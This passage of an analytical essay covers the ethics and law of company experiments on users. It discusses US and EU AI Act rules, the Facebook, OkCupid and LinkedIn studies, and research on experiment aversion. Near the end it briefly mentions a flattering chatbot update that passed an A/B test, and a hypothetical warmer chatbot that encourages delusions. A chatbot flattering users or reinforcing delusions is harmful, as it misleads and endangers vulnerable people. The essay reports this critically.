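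A waiver of consent for ChatGPT would have faced two obstacles. OpenAI already showed every new user an opening screen, so asking for consent was practicable. It also released the system partly to discover unknown risks, so a board would have found it hard to conclude that the risk was minimal. Miller was therefore right that a university would have faced questions that OpenAI did not, but that was because of a gap in the law, not because OpenAI broke it.

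### American rules that reach further

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on review boards and consent, which apply regardless of federal funding. They cover clinical investigations of the products it regulates, including software that counts as a medical device. A company running a trial to win approval for a chatbot that treats depression must submit the trial to a review board and get the patients' informed consent. Since January 2024, boards have been able to waive consent for some studies with minimal risk.

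The FDA decides whether software is a medical device by its intended use, which it judges largely from the maker's own claims. OpenAI stated on ChatGPT's opening screen that it was "not intended to give advice". People can still ask about their symptoms, but such wording helps keep a chatbot outside the FDA's rules. It is not conclusive, because the agency can also consider how the company promotes the product.

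Maryland went further in 2002 with a law that forbids anyone to do research on human subjects except in accordance with the federal regulations, whoever funds the research. The year before, a healthy volunteer had died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and the state's highest court had allowed families to sue a Baltimore institute over a study of lead paint in children's homes. The Common Rule allows such a law because it does not displace state laws that give subjects additional protection.

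Maryland's law removes the funding condition but keeps the others. A mood test would therefore need a review board, but a button-colour test would not, because it still isn't research. In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry asked the state's attorney general to act against Facebook on this basis, but no public enforcement followed. It is unclear how far the law applies to a Californian company with users in Maryland. Miller's argument would have a better chance under this law than under federal law, but it would still require showing that OpenAI designed the release to produce generalizable knowledge.

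US Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the DETOUR Act in 2019, and it was reintroduced in 2021 and 2023 without passing. The bill mainly targeted dark patterns, which are screen designs that trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. But the 2019 version would also have stopped online services with more than 100 million users from dividing people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. Each company would have needed an independent review board with the power to approve, change or reject such research. It would also have had to tell users, at least every 90 days, about research meant to increase engagement or sales.

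The bill would have removed the two main ways to avoid the Common Rule. It would have applied regardless of federal funding, and the board would have reviewed behavioural research whatever its purpose, so a company could not have avoided review by saying it was only improving its own product. But the bill might have been too broad. A button-colour test also studies behaviour, and a company that runs 20,000 tests a year could not easily get everyone's consent to each.

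The bill would also have missed most of the danger in a launch. A new product has no users on its first day, so even ChatGPT would have been below the bill's threshold for its first weeks. A company also doesn't divide people into groups when it gives everyone the same chatbot. The bill would have had much more effect on later A/B tests of ChatGPT than on the release that worried Miller.

### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

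The EU's AI Act treats AI systems mainly as products. It does not cover most testing before a system goes on the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes the changes the EU made in July 2026.

Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The company must be gathering reliable data and checking that the system meets the Act's requirements. The trial does not count as putting the system on the market, provided it meets the conditions in Article 60, or those in Article 57 for trials in a "regulatory sandbox", where an authority supervises the work. The company can then try the system on real people before meeting all the requirements for a finished product.

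Article 60 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. A company that wants to test a system for ranking job applicants, for example, must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The Common Rule is stricter, because federally supported research that needs a board's approval cannot begin without it.

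The company must also register the test and run it for no longer than necessary, up to six months. It can extend the test by another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test. The company must report any serious incident, and it must either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. The authority can make unannounced inspections, and the company is liable under the ordinary law for any damage it causes.

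The job applicants must give informed consent, as described in Article 61. Before the test, the company must tell them the test's nature and aims, how long they will take part, any inconvenience they may face, and whom to contact. They can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must keep a dated record of their consent and give them a copy. There is no general waiver like the one in the Common Rule. The exception is for law enforcement, where asking for consent might make the test impossible, but the test still must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

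The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. If the system ranks a good applicant last, the employer must be able to ignore the ranking and consider that person properly. This protection is sensible for recorded decisions but would be much harder to apply to a conversation, because a company cannot make a user forget a chatbot's bad advice, even if it deletes the advice from its records.

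### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, extended Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices and toys. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft if they first set up a framework for them. These frameworks must keep most of Article 60's protections, including consent and the time limits, but not the condition that decisions be reversible. That omission is understandable, since nobody can undo the effects of a car braking too late, but it removes the protection from tests where a mistake could be fatal.

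According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026), the new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

As of December 2026, this has the perverse result that the Act gives companies little reason to test before they launch. A company that simply starts selling its applicant-ranking system does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. If the system is on the market before those requirements take effect, they will apply only after its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that instead runs a careful trial under Article 60 has to write a plan, get consent and finish within months.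 It is unclear whether Article 60 binds anyone before December 2027, because the article that defines high-risk systems has also been postponed.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even when a company is running a test. An AI-driven version of the mood experiment could violate the ban, but only if the harm was significant.

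### Why general chatbots fall outside

Companies usually offer chatbots such as ChatGPT for almost any purpose, not specifically for hiring, credit scoring or another high-risk use, so Article 60 does not apply to them. Under the Act, a company makes a system available on the market when it supplies it as part of its business, even if users pay nothing. EU law would therefore treat a launch like ChatGPT's as a product launch from the first day, even if the company called it a free preview.

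The science exemption would not cover it either, because that is only for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Article 60 deals with testing before a system goes on the market, so it does not cover later A/B tests of new versions of a chatbot. The company has other duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and the makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. But the Act does not require the company to get users' consent to a trial or to end the trial after six months.

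This can change depending on what the company says the chatbot is for, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions, advertising and other statements. If a company began to market its general chatbot as a tool for choosing between job applicants, it could fall into the high-risk category, and a trial of the new tool before its release could come under Article 60.

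## Platform experiments that caused public controversy

The public rarely hears about A/B tests, so most of the argument about them concerns a few that companies chose to publish. Facebook's mood study and OkCupid's false compatibility scores became public in the summer of 2014, and LinkedIn's tests on job contacts became public in 2022. The Common Rule did not cover the companies' own testing in any of these cases. Many people were angry anyway, though not always about the test with the most at stake.

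### How Facebook altered the News Feed

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, because friends produce more than most people could read. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook changed that selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread through written posts alone. It also tested a popular theory that seeing other people's happiness on Facebook makes users miserable. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student.

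In one experiment Facebook withheld some of the positive posts from users' feeds, and in a parallel one it withheld some of the negative posts. Software counted a post as positive if it contained a word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained a word from a negative list. This method is crude, since "not happy" contains a positive word. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the user's ID number. A withheld post could still appear on another visit, and it was always visible on the page of the friend who posted it.

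Each experiment needed its own control group because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts removes 4.68% of the feed, compared with 2.24% for a tenth of the negative posts. Facebook removed matching shares of posts at random from the control groups' feeds, so that any difference would come from the emotional content rather than the number of missing posts.

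The researchers then measured how many of the words in people's own updates were positive or negative. The changes, in percentage points of all the words people wrote, were tiny:

| What Facebook withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | down 0.1 | up 0.04 |
| Negative posts | up 0.06 | down 0.07 |

Kramer said, in a summary quoted by Business Insider, that people produced one fewer emotional word per thousand. The largest effect was a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If you randomly picked one person whose friends' positive posts Facebook had withheld and one from the control group, the first would have used the smaller share of positive words about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there had been no effect.

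The change in how much people wrote was easier to see. Users wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. This result may have been more useful to a company that sells advertising, and the paper describes the study as testing whether emotional posts are more engaging.

### What a small average says about harm

People may change what they write without feeling any different. Someone who has just read about a friend's bereavement might put off a cheerful post out of tact. Yarkoni (2014), in *In defense of Facebook*, argued that the effects were so small that a few such changes could explain them. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* states flatly that the study harmed its participants, but the word counts do not establish that. Participants could still have good reason to object to being manipulated, even if it did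 not harm them.

The small average effect does not show that everyone was safe, either. Positive words made up about 5% of what users wrote, and withholding positive posts lowered this by 0.1 percentage points. That drop could mean that everyone used slightly fewer positive words, or that one person in 50 stopped using them altogether and nobody else changed. Roughly 155,000 people posted in each group, so one in 50 would be about 3,100 people. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published averages cannot rule it out.

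They also leave out people who wrote nothing. The four groups total about 620,000, so some 69,000 people in the experiment apparently did not post that week. A user who became too unhappy to post would have been among them. The groups were similar in size, so a mass withdrawal is unlikely, but a few dozen people in serious trouble would not have noticeably changed the totals.

Facebook also altered some users' feeds much more than others. At the highest level, it withheld 90% of positive posts, or about 42% of a typical feed. The only selection condition the paper gives is using Facebook in English. It does not mention excluding teenagers or people who had written about suicide, or monitoring users for distress during the week. Good Authority's *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?* considers it unlikely that the study caused any suicide, but argues that the researchers should have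 thought about what their changes might trigger.

Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale. They estimated that even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, which could have consequences for public health. This is a fair argument for doing the research, but it also makes the risk to participants harder to dismiss as trivial.

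### Consent, Cornell and the journal

The researchers made their case for consent in one sentence, writing that the study was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, to which all users agree, "constituting informed consent for this research." Just before that, they explained that software counted the words, so no researcher read anyone's posts. This addressed a worry about privacy, but the main complaint was that Facebook had altered what people saw.

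The Facebook policy in force during the experiment dated from September 2011. The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014), a collection of sources by the law professor James Grimmelmann, lists a Forbes article reporting that Facebook got permission for "research" four months after the experiment. Mentioning research earlier would have made little difference, because users could not have learned from a general policy what this study was for, what it might do to them or how to leave it.

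Cornell's review board decided it did not need to review the study. According to the university's statement, quoted in VentureBeat's *Cornell University* (2014), Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. The board concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research". A Cornell spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun that Hancock and Guillory had only taken part in initial discussions and analysed the results.

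The paper, however, credits all three authors with designing the research. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer told VentureBeat that helping to design a study is part of the research. She still thought Cornell had applied the rules correctly, because non-binding federal guidance did not count such a contribution as "engaging" the university in research. On that reading, academics can help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without university review, as long as the company carries it out. Cornell's decision was therefore defensible, but it determined who was responsible for the experiment without judging whether the experiment was acceptable.

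The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) received the paper in October 2013, 21 months after the experiment had ended. The journal could still refuse to publish the results, but it was too late to protect the people studied. According to The Laboratorium, Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told reporters that the journal should not second-guess the relevant review board. However, the board had not judged the experiment's merits.

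After the outcry, PNAS published an "expression of concern", a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Editor-in-chief Verma (2014) acknowledged in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most instances under the Common Rule, and that PNAS policy is to follow the rule. He called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with those principles.

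Verma said only that there might have been a problem with consent, not that it was missing. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He defended the decision to publish as appropriate given the information the authors had provided, and he did not fault Cornell or question the findings. He did not discuss whether the experiment could have harmed anyone. The correction published alongside his notice dealt only with Guillory's affiliation.

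Verma also left open whether the paper had met PNAS's own policy, which the journal said required more than the law did.

Kramer apologised on his Facebook page for how the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, and wrote that its benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety" (Lorenzetti, 2014, *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions*). He was apologising mainly for the effects of publication, since users would have had none of that anxiety if Facebook had run the same experiment and kept quiet.

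### OkCupid's false match scores

Four weeks later, the dating site OkCupid described some of its own experiments on users, with less regret. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a post on the company's blog, Rudder (2014) told readers that anyone who uses the internet is "the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time".

Two of OkCupid's experiments hid parts of users' profiles. On 15 January 2013, the site removed everyone's photographs for seven hours to promote a blind-date app. When it restored them, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without photographs, and those conversations "melted away". In a separate test, OkCupid hid the text of some users' profiles half the time and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of how others rated them.

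The controversial test involved OkCupid's "match percentage", its estimate of how compatible two people are. The company suspected that the score might work only because people believed it. It told pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%. These users sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. The company then told some well-matched pairs that they were a bad match.

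Facebook had withheld information from users, but OkCupid gave them false information. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* makes a similar distinction, listing Facebook's study under missing consent and a Twitter experiment with fake accounts under deception. Facebook's users could have known that the feed was a selection, although many did not. OkCupid users who saw a 90% compatibility score had no reason to suspect that the company had calculated 30%, and they had come to the site to learn how compatible they were with other people.

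OkCupid came closer than Facebook to meeting the Belmont Report's condition that subjects be told afterwards about withheld information, because it notified users of the correct score when the experiment ended, according to a footnote in Rudder's post. But it had a weaker case than Facebook that its study needed deception. To find out whether its formula worked without the power of suggestion, OkCupid could have hidden the score from some users and checked whether well-matched pairs still got on better than badly matched ones. It needed false scores only to measure how much they could influence people.

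Readers of the blog made some of these points. One, who had run psychology experiments, accepted the first two tests as ordinary A/B testing but wrote of the third, "You're just lying to people." He thought the lie was fairly benign but wanted an independent group to review such plans. Another pointed out that four messages might show only that people trusted the score enough to give each other a chance, not that they liked each other. A correction also comes too late for someone who ignored a good match because OkCupid had called it a bad one.

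### LinkedIn's experiments with job contacts

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests new contacts. In tests in 2015 and 2019, the company randomly varied these suggestions for more than 20 million people. Some users formed more "weak ties", meaning connections to people with whom they shared few contacts, and others formed fewer. Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022) noted that the company did not tell users about the tests while running them.

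LinkedIn designed the tests to improve its suggestions. After the first wave, researchers at LinkedIn and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw that the results could also test a famous sociological theory that people find jobs through acquaintances more than through close friends. MIT's review board approved the resulting retrospective study of LinkedIn's tests, which *Science* published in September 2022.

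The theory largely held up. According to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, moderately weak contacts (about ten mutual connections) were twice as likely as strong contacts (more than 20) to lead to a job at the contact's company. The chance that any single connection leads to a job is still small, well below 1% before doubling. But users made about two billion new connections during the tests. If the chance rose from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a million connections would lead to 1,000 more such jobs, although some of the people hired would have found work elsewhere.

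Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn researcher and co-author of the study, said, "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job." Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, thought the findings suggested that some users had better access to jobs than others. Zimmer's reading fits the study better, because if weak ties help people find work, a version of the feature that produced fewer of them was probably worse for some job seekers. In LinkedIn's defence, it did not know beforehand which version would help more, which is the usual justification for random assignment.

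Sinan Aral, the MIT professor who led the study, said the aim was to learn from 20 million people and then give everyone a better algorithm. When the article was published, LinkedIn had not changed "People You May Know", the feature it had tested, in response to the study. It had used the findings in several other features, including one that tells members when a connection is hiring.

LinkedIn told members in its privacy policy that it used their data for research. Its policy for outside researchers said that they could not "experiment or perform tests on our members", but LinkedIn did not tell members in either document that it might do so itself. The company said it had answered its research questions "without any experimentation on members", although the published study counted more than four million "experimental subjects" in the first wave alone. LinkedIn may have meant that the researchers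 only analysed tests it had already run, but those tests still affected members' contacts.

### Comparing the three companies

| | Facebook | OkCupid | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Withheld posts without saying so | Showed false scores | Varied suggestions without saying so |
| Stakes | Mood, and perhaps mental health | Dates and relationships | Jobs and income |
| Size of effect | About one emotional word in 1,000 | More first messages and more real conversations | Twice the chance of a job through a contact, from a very low base |
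| Publication | Scientific journal | Company blog | Scientific journal |
| What users learned afterwards | That the study had happened, but not whether they were in it | The correct score | That the tests had happened, through the study and the press |

OkCupid's test was the most dishonest, but OkCupid was also the only company that later corrected what it had told people. LinkedIn didn't lie to users in a comparable way, but missing out on a job can harm someone more than missing a date or feeling gloomy for a week. A rule against deception would have prevented OkCupid's test but not LinkedIn's experiments. If a company's duties depend on risk, LinkedIn's experiments needed the closest review beforehand, even though a list of suggested contacts seems like a mundane feature.

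### Why published studies drew the anger

According to VentureBeat, Facebook's mood study was one of the few experiments of its kind to attract any criticism. The simplest explanation is that people cannot object to a test they have never heard of. In 2014 Goel reported in the New York Times that Google and Yahoo also watched how people used search results and news articles and adjusted what they showed. But publication does not fully explain the difference. In 2012 Facebook had published an experiment that involved a national election and far more people than the mood study. It showed that an election-day message, tested on 61 million users, encouraged about 340,000 more people to vote.

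A survey from the first days of July 2014 helps to separate the possible reasons for public disapproval. In *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) described Facebook's experiment to 3,539 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of those who had already heard about the real study, 47% said the researchers should not be allowed to go ahead, compared with 23% of those who had not.

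News coverage may have turned people against the study, or told them about the missing consent, which the survey did not mention. Or people who follow such news may disapprove of research more generally. The survey gives some evidence against this last explanation, because people who knew about the Facebook study were only five or six points more critical of two controversial university experiments.

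Schechter and Bravo-Lillo also described different versions of the Facebook experiment to different respondents. Disapproval stayed at 24% when the description did not mention a scientific paper, so respondents did not seem to mind publication itself. Disapproval fell to 14% in a version where Facebook added extra positive posts and hid none, although users would have known no more about the experiment. Respondents seem to have cared a good deal about what Facebook did to the feed, especially about making it sadder.

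Because the survey left out consent, its figures may understate how many people would object to the real study. The figures also suggest that a review board's approval does not ensure public approval. Among people who had not heard about Facebook's study, 29% disapproved of an experiment, approved by a university board, that tried to trick students into giving up their passwords.

People who commented on the news were reacting to more than the experiment. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 reader comments on 20 British and American news articles. Some commenters were shocked that Facebook experimented on users at all. Others were upset to discover that an algorithm chose what appeared in the News Feed, as it had long before the study and continued to do afterwards. Many feared for depressed or suicidal users. Some, including people who did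 not use Facebook, blamed users for trusting the company. Still others saw nothing wrong because companies test things all the time.

Commenters rarely weighed any benefit of the research against its risks, as a review board would. They repeatedly asked whether they had been in the experiment but had no way to find out. Comment sections attract people with strong opinions, so Hallinan and colleagues can show what people objected to but not how common each objection was. The same caution applies to a Guardian reader poll they cite, in which 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook.

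This research suggests why LinkedIn's experiments might upset people less despite their higher stakes. They did not lead people to imagine a suicidal user being made sadder, and their results were easy to present as career advice, as Scientific American did in the headline *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*. Public anger is good evidence that a company has done something its users did not expect, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the company risked.

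Some researchers responded to the controversy by changing their methods. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited ethical worries about manipulating content and instead observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week. Observation avoids interfering with anyone, but it makes it harder to tell whether one person's mood affected another's, since friends may be sad on the same day because they heard the same bad news.

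Others worried that companies would stop publishing. Eric Meslin, a bioethicist quoted in Relias Media's *Special Report*, warned that singling out Facebook could drive research underground. In Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik reports the argument that companies did keep running such experiments but stopped talking about them. He also notes that the debate may have helped persuade Facebook to set up an internal review process. LinkedIn did publish in 2022, but outsiders cannot count the studies that companies kept to themselves.

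## Should company tests face the same rules as academic research?

Some people who commented on Facebook's mood study saw nothing wrong with it, because companies change their products all the time. Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who thought Cornell had applied the rules correctly, developed this reaction, arguing that if a company may change its website for everyone without asking, it seems odd to forbid it from changing the site for half its users to find out whether the change helps.

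Meyer compared a test with an untested launch. Other writers compare company research with academic research and ask why only academics need permission.

### The A/B illusion

Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, coined the term "A/B illusion" for the mistake of being more suspicious of a company that randomly gives users one of two versions than of a company that gives everyone the same untested version. The argument runs roughly as follows:

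1. It would be acceptable to give everyone version A without asking them.
2. It would be acceptable to give everyone version B without asking them.
3. Nobody has good evidence that one version is better for users than the other.
4. In a random test, each user simply gets A or B.
5. So it is acceptable to assign users to A or B at random and learn from the results.

Lack of consent can't make a company's test worse than a launch, because users would not have consented to the launch either. Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, argues that testing two versions on people without their consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one version on all of them.

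The education company Pearson randomly varied its maths and computer science software so that students at different schools saw one of two kinds of encouraging message, or none. Critics condemned the test when the press reported it. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, knew of nobody who had complained about the earlier software, which had no such messages. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made its product worse if it had added the messages for everyone without testing them.

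The argument also applies to launches. Meyer and Chabris point out in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* that when Facebook started, it gave people a radically new way to share emotional news, with unknown effects on their moods. OkCupid sent people on dates chosen by an algorithm without knowing whether the algorithm worked. Neither launch caused the alarm that the companies' later experiments did.

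Meyer's argument shows that a test and a launch deserve similar treatment, but not that the launch was acceptable. Someone can accept the argument and consistently think both needed safeguards, a conclusion companies may not like. Meyer and colleagues agree that people can often reasonably insist on being asked before anyone imposes an untested policy on them.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

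Meyer and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and displaying them on posters scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster scored 2.74.

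The researchers found a similar but generally smaller gap in six of seven other areas, including genetic testing and self-driving cars. The exception was basic income. Healthcare workers shared the public's dislike of medical tests, and scientific education made almost no difference.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons for objecting to tests. In four of the studies, 18% of those who read about a test complained that patients had not agreed to it or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. About 24% objected that the test was an experiment, for example by saying that it treated people like guinea pigs. Only one of the 791 people who read about a policy made that complaint, although the policies were just as untested.

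Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn came to the opposite conclusion in *Critical Condition*, which reports six studies of changes and experiments by companies. Participants accepted an experiment if they accepted all the policies in it, even when it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. If they found one policy unacceptable, they also disapproved of the experiment, but less strongly than they disapproved of that policy.

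The two groups disagree about what to compare a test with. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, use desserts to illustrate the problem. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30% of people, but an experiment that hands out one or the other at random is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them object to experiments in general. They therefore argue that the fair comparison is between a person's rating of the test and the same person's rating of whichever policy they like less.

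When Meyer and colleagues gave participants a scenario about retirement plans, 19.4% objected to one policy, 19.4% to the other and 36.8% to a test comparing the two. If different people disliked each policy, about 38.8% would have had a reason to object to the test. In all seven non-hospital areas, the share who objected to the test was below the sum of the shares who objected to each policy, or within half a percentage point of it. These results don't rule out a dislike of experiments, since some people probably disliked both policies, but the higher rate of objection to tests is not enough to prove one.

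Each participant had rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues used a new survey of 99 people to help estimate how the same person would have rated both policies. On average, the tests in the seven areas scored 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the dislike of experiments had disappeared.

Critics had a different objection to the hospital scenario. Only participants who read about the test learned that the director had two ways to prevent deadly infections and was using just one for each patient. These participants may have objected to the withheld protection rather than the experiment.

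*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) then reported five new studies in which 1,955 people each rated both policies and the test. These ratings made the stricter comparison possible without estimates.

| Scenario | Average for each person's less-liked policy | Average for the test | Ranked the test best | Ranked the test worst |
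|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the test below even the policy they liked less. This answers the statistical objection, but not the objection about the hospital scenario. Opinion was also divided. In the drug scenario, most people thought the test was the best option, but a large minority disliked it enough to pull the average down.

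Later studies have not settled how general the effect is. For *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (2023), Mažar worked with two Aarhus University researchers, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, according to the university's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. They found the effect when they repeated an original study directly, but not when they ran six variations on it. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the variations changed too many things at once to show why the effect had gone, and that it had still appeared on some measures.

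Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% of people rated a test comparing two policies below both policies, and between 6% and 35% rated it above both. The average dislike was small or absent for tests of COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people didn't expect doctors to know the answer already. The two sides were still arguing in May 2024, when Mažar's group published *Reply to Vogt et al*, whose subtitle is a question about what it means for a phenomenon to generalize.

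The evidence suggests that many people dislike some experiments more than either of the policies being tested, but how many depends heavily on the scenario. The clearest cases are mostly medical, whereas *Critical Condition* studied companies and found no such dislike. In the 2014 survey about Facebook, disapproval also varied with the scenario, falling when the imagined experiment added happy posts instead of hiding any. Facebook's critics were probably objecting more to a sadder feed than to random assignment, so calling their reaction an illusion does not address their objection.

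### When the argument fails

Meyer's argument works only if the company could acceptably give either version to everyone. If the company suspects that version B harms people, it may not give B to everyone, so it cannot use the argument to justify giving B to half of them. Meyer and colleagues accept that many ethicists would condemn a trial that gave people a treatment known to be inferior. Cases where the company only suspects harm are harder to judge. If general unease about anything new were enough to block a test, all testing would stop, but a specific warning from the company's own testers should count for more.

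Sometimes the problem may lie in the existing version rather than the new one. If a company has a cheap and safe repair, testing it on half of its users leaves the other half with a fault that the company could have fixed.

Companies create some versions only for a test and would never launch them. OkCupid could not have told every pair that they were a 90% match, because the score would have become useless. Facebook had no apparent plan to hide 90% of anyone's happy posts permanently. Meyer could reply that Facebook's algorithm already left out many posts, and may have left out happy ones without anyone noticing. That is a reasonable defence of the milder changes but not of the most extreme ones. The comparison with an ordinary launch helps a company only if it would be willing to announce version B and give it to everyone.

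Deception often fails the same check. OkCupid lied to some of its users, so its test was not simply a comparison of two acceptable services. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says the risk of A/B testing is usually minimal, but recommends that researchers who plan to deceive or manipulate people get their consent first, or explain what was done afterwards if asking first would spoil the study. Many participants in *Critical Condition* were less concerned about deception, but they were judging what a company did to other people.

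Profit raises a different problem, because a company may measure sales rather than what is good for its users. Much of the appeal of Meyer's argument comes from the idea that testing protects people from bad guesses, and a test can do that only if it measures their benefit. Still, a company does not wrong its users just by counting sales if both versions are acceptable, and its interests may even coincide with theirs. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, describe a change that raised revenue dramatically without significantly worsening the measures of user experience.

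Testing designs for profit can leave users worse off than guessing would. Suppose a company has two designs for a subscription page, and one makes more money because people cannot find the cancel button. If the company tossed a coin, it would pick that design half the time, but if it tested both for revenue, it would pick that design almost every time.

### Two versions of a chatbot

Suppose a company has a chatbot with 10 million users and plans to replace it with a warmer version. Nobody knows that the warmer version will seriously harm one user in 10,000, for example by encouraging a delusion. If the company launches it for everyone, about 1,000 people will be harmed. If it first tests the new version on 1% of users, about ten people will be harmed. Meyer is right that the test is better than the launch, provided the company notices the ten cases and stops.

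The company may not notice the ten people harmed in the test if it measures only how often people return and how many answers they like. The warmer version could then win, and the company would launch it with more confidence than before. In that case, the risk those ten people took would have protected nobody. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update in 2025 gave similarly misleading reassurance.

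It is also harder to show that either version of a chatbot would be acceptable to impose on users. A company that changes a chatbot's personality cannot check every conversation the new version will have, the way a hospital can check a poster before putting it up. The company may therefore call the two versions equally safe only because it has not looked for a difference. Not knowing is a reason to test more on staff and paid volunteers before enrolling the public.

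A test is easier to judge when the company knows what it is changing. Testing a shorter greeting needs little justification. Removing a warning about suicide from half of users' conversations to see whether they stay longer would be wrong, because the company could not justify removing it from all of them.

### Why research gets special treatment

Many universities would require some form of ethical clearance even for a harmless test. A scientist who wants to interview people must usually get approval from a review board, but a journalist can ask the same people the same questions without it. *Terracotta*, which describes software for running experiments in education, similarly argues that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class is running a kind of uncontrolled experiment. The risk to students is much the same as in formal research, but schools regard the teacher's trial as professional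 development.

In 2010 the philosophers James Wilson and David Hunter used the term "research exceptionalism" for regulating research more strictly than equally risky activities. They rejected the usual reasons for doing so, but thought there were better ones: research often imposes risks on people for someone else's benefit, it depends on public trust, and its moral questions are complicated enough to need a committee.

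The argument about risk and benefit is the best of these, and it applies to companies at least as well as to universities. A user who gets the worse version of a chatbot loses out, while later users and the company's shareholders benefit. But the argument also applies to an early launch, since the first users find faults that the company then repairs for everyone else.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson was more sceptical in 2011. He asked what justifies stricter rules for research than for other activities, and thought the case for them was weak. He argued that if people are going to do something dangerous, it is usually better to do it as research, because somebody learns from it. This is close to Meyer's view, but Hansson did not want to relax the rules for scientists. He hoped research ethics would inspire higher standards elsewhere.

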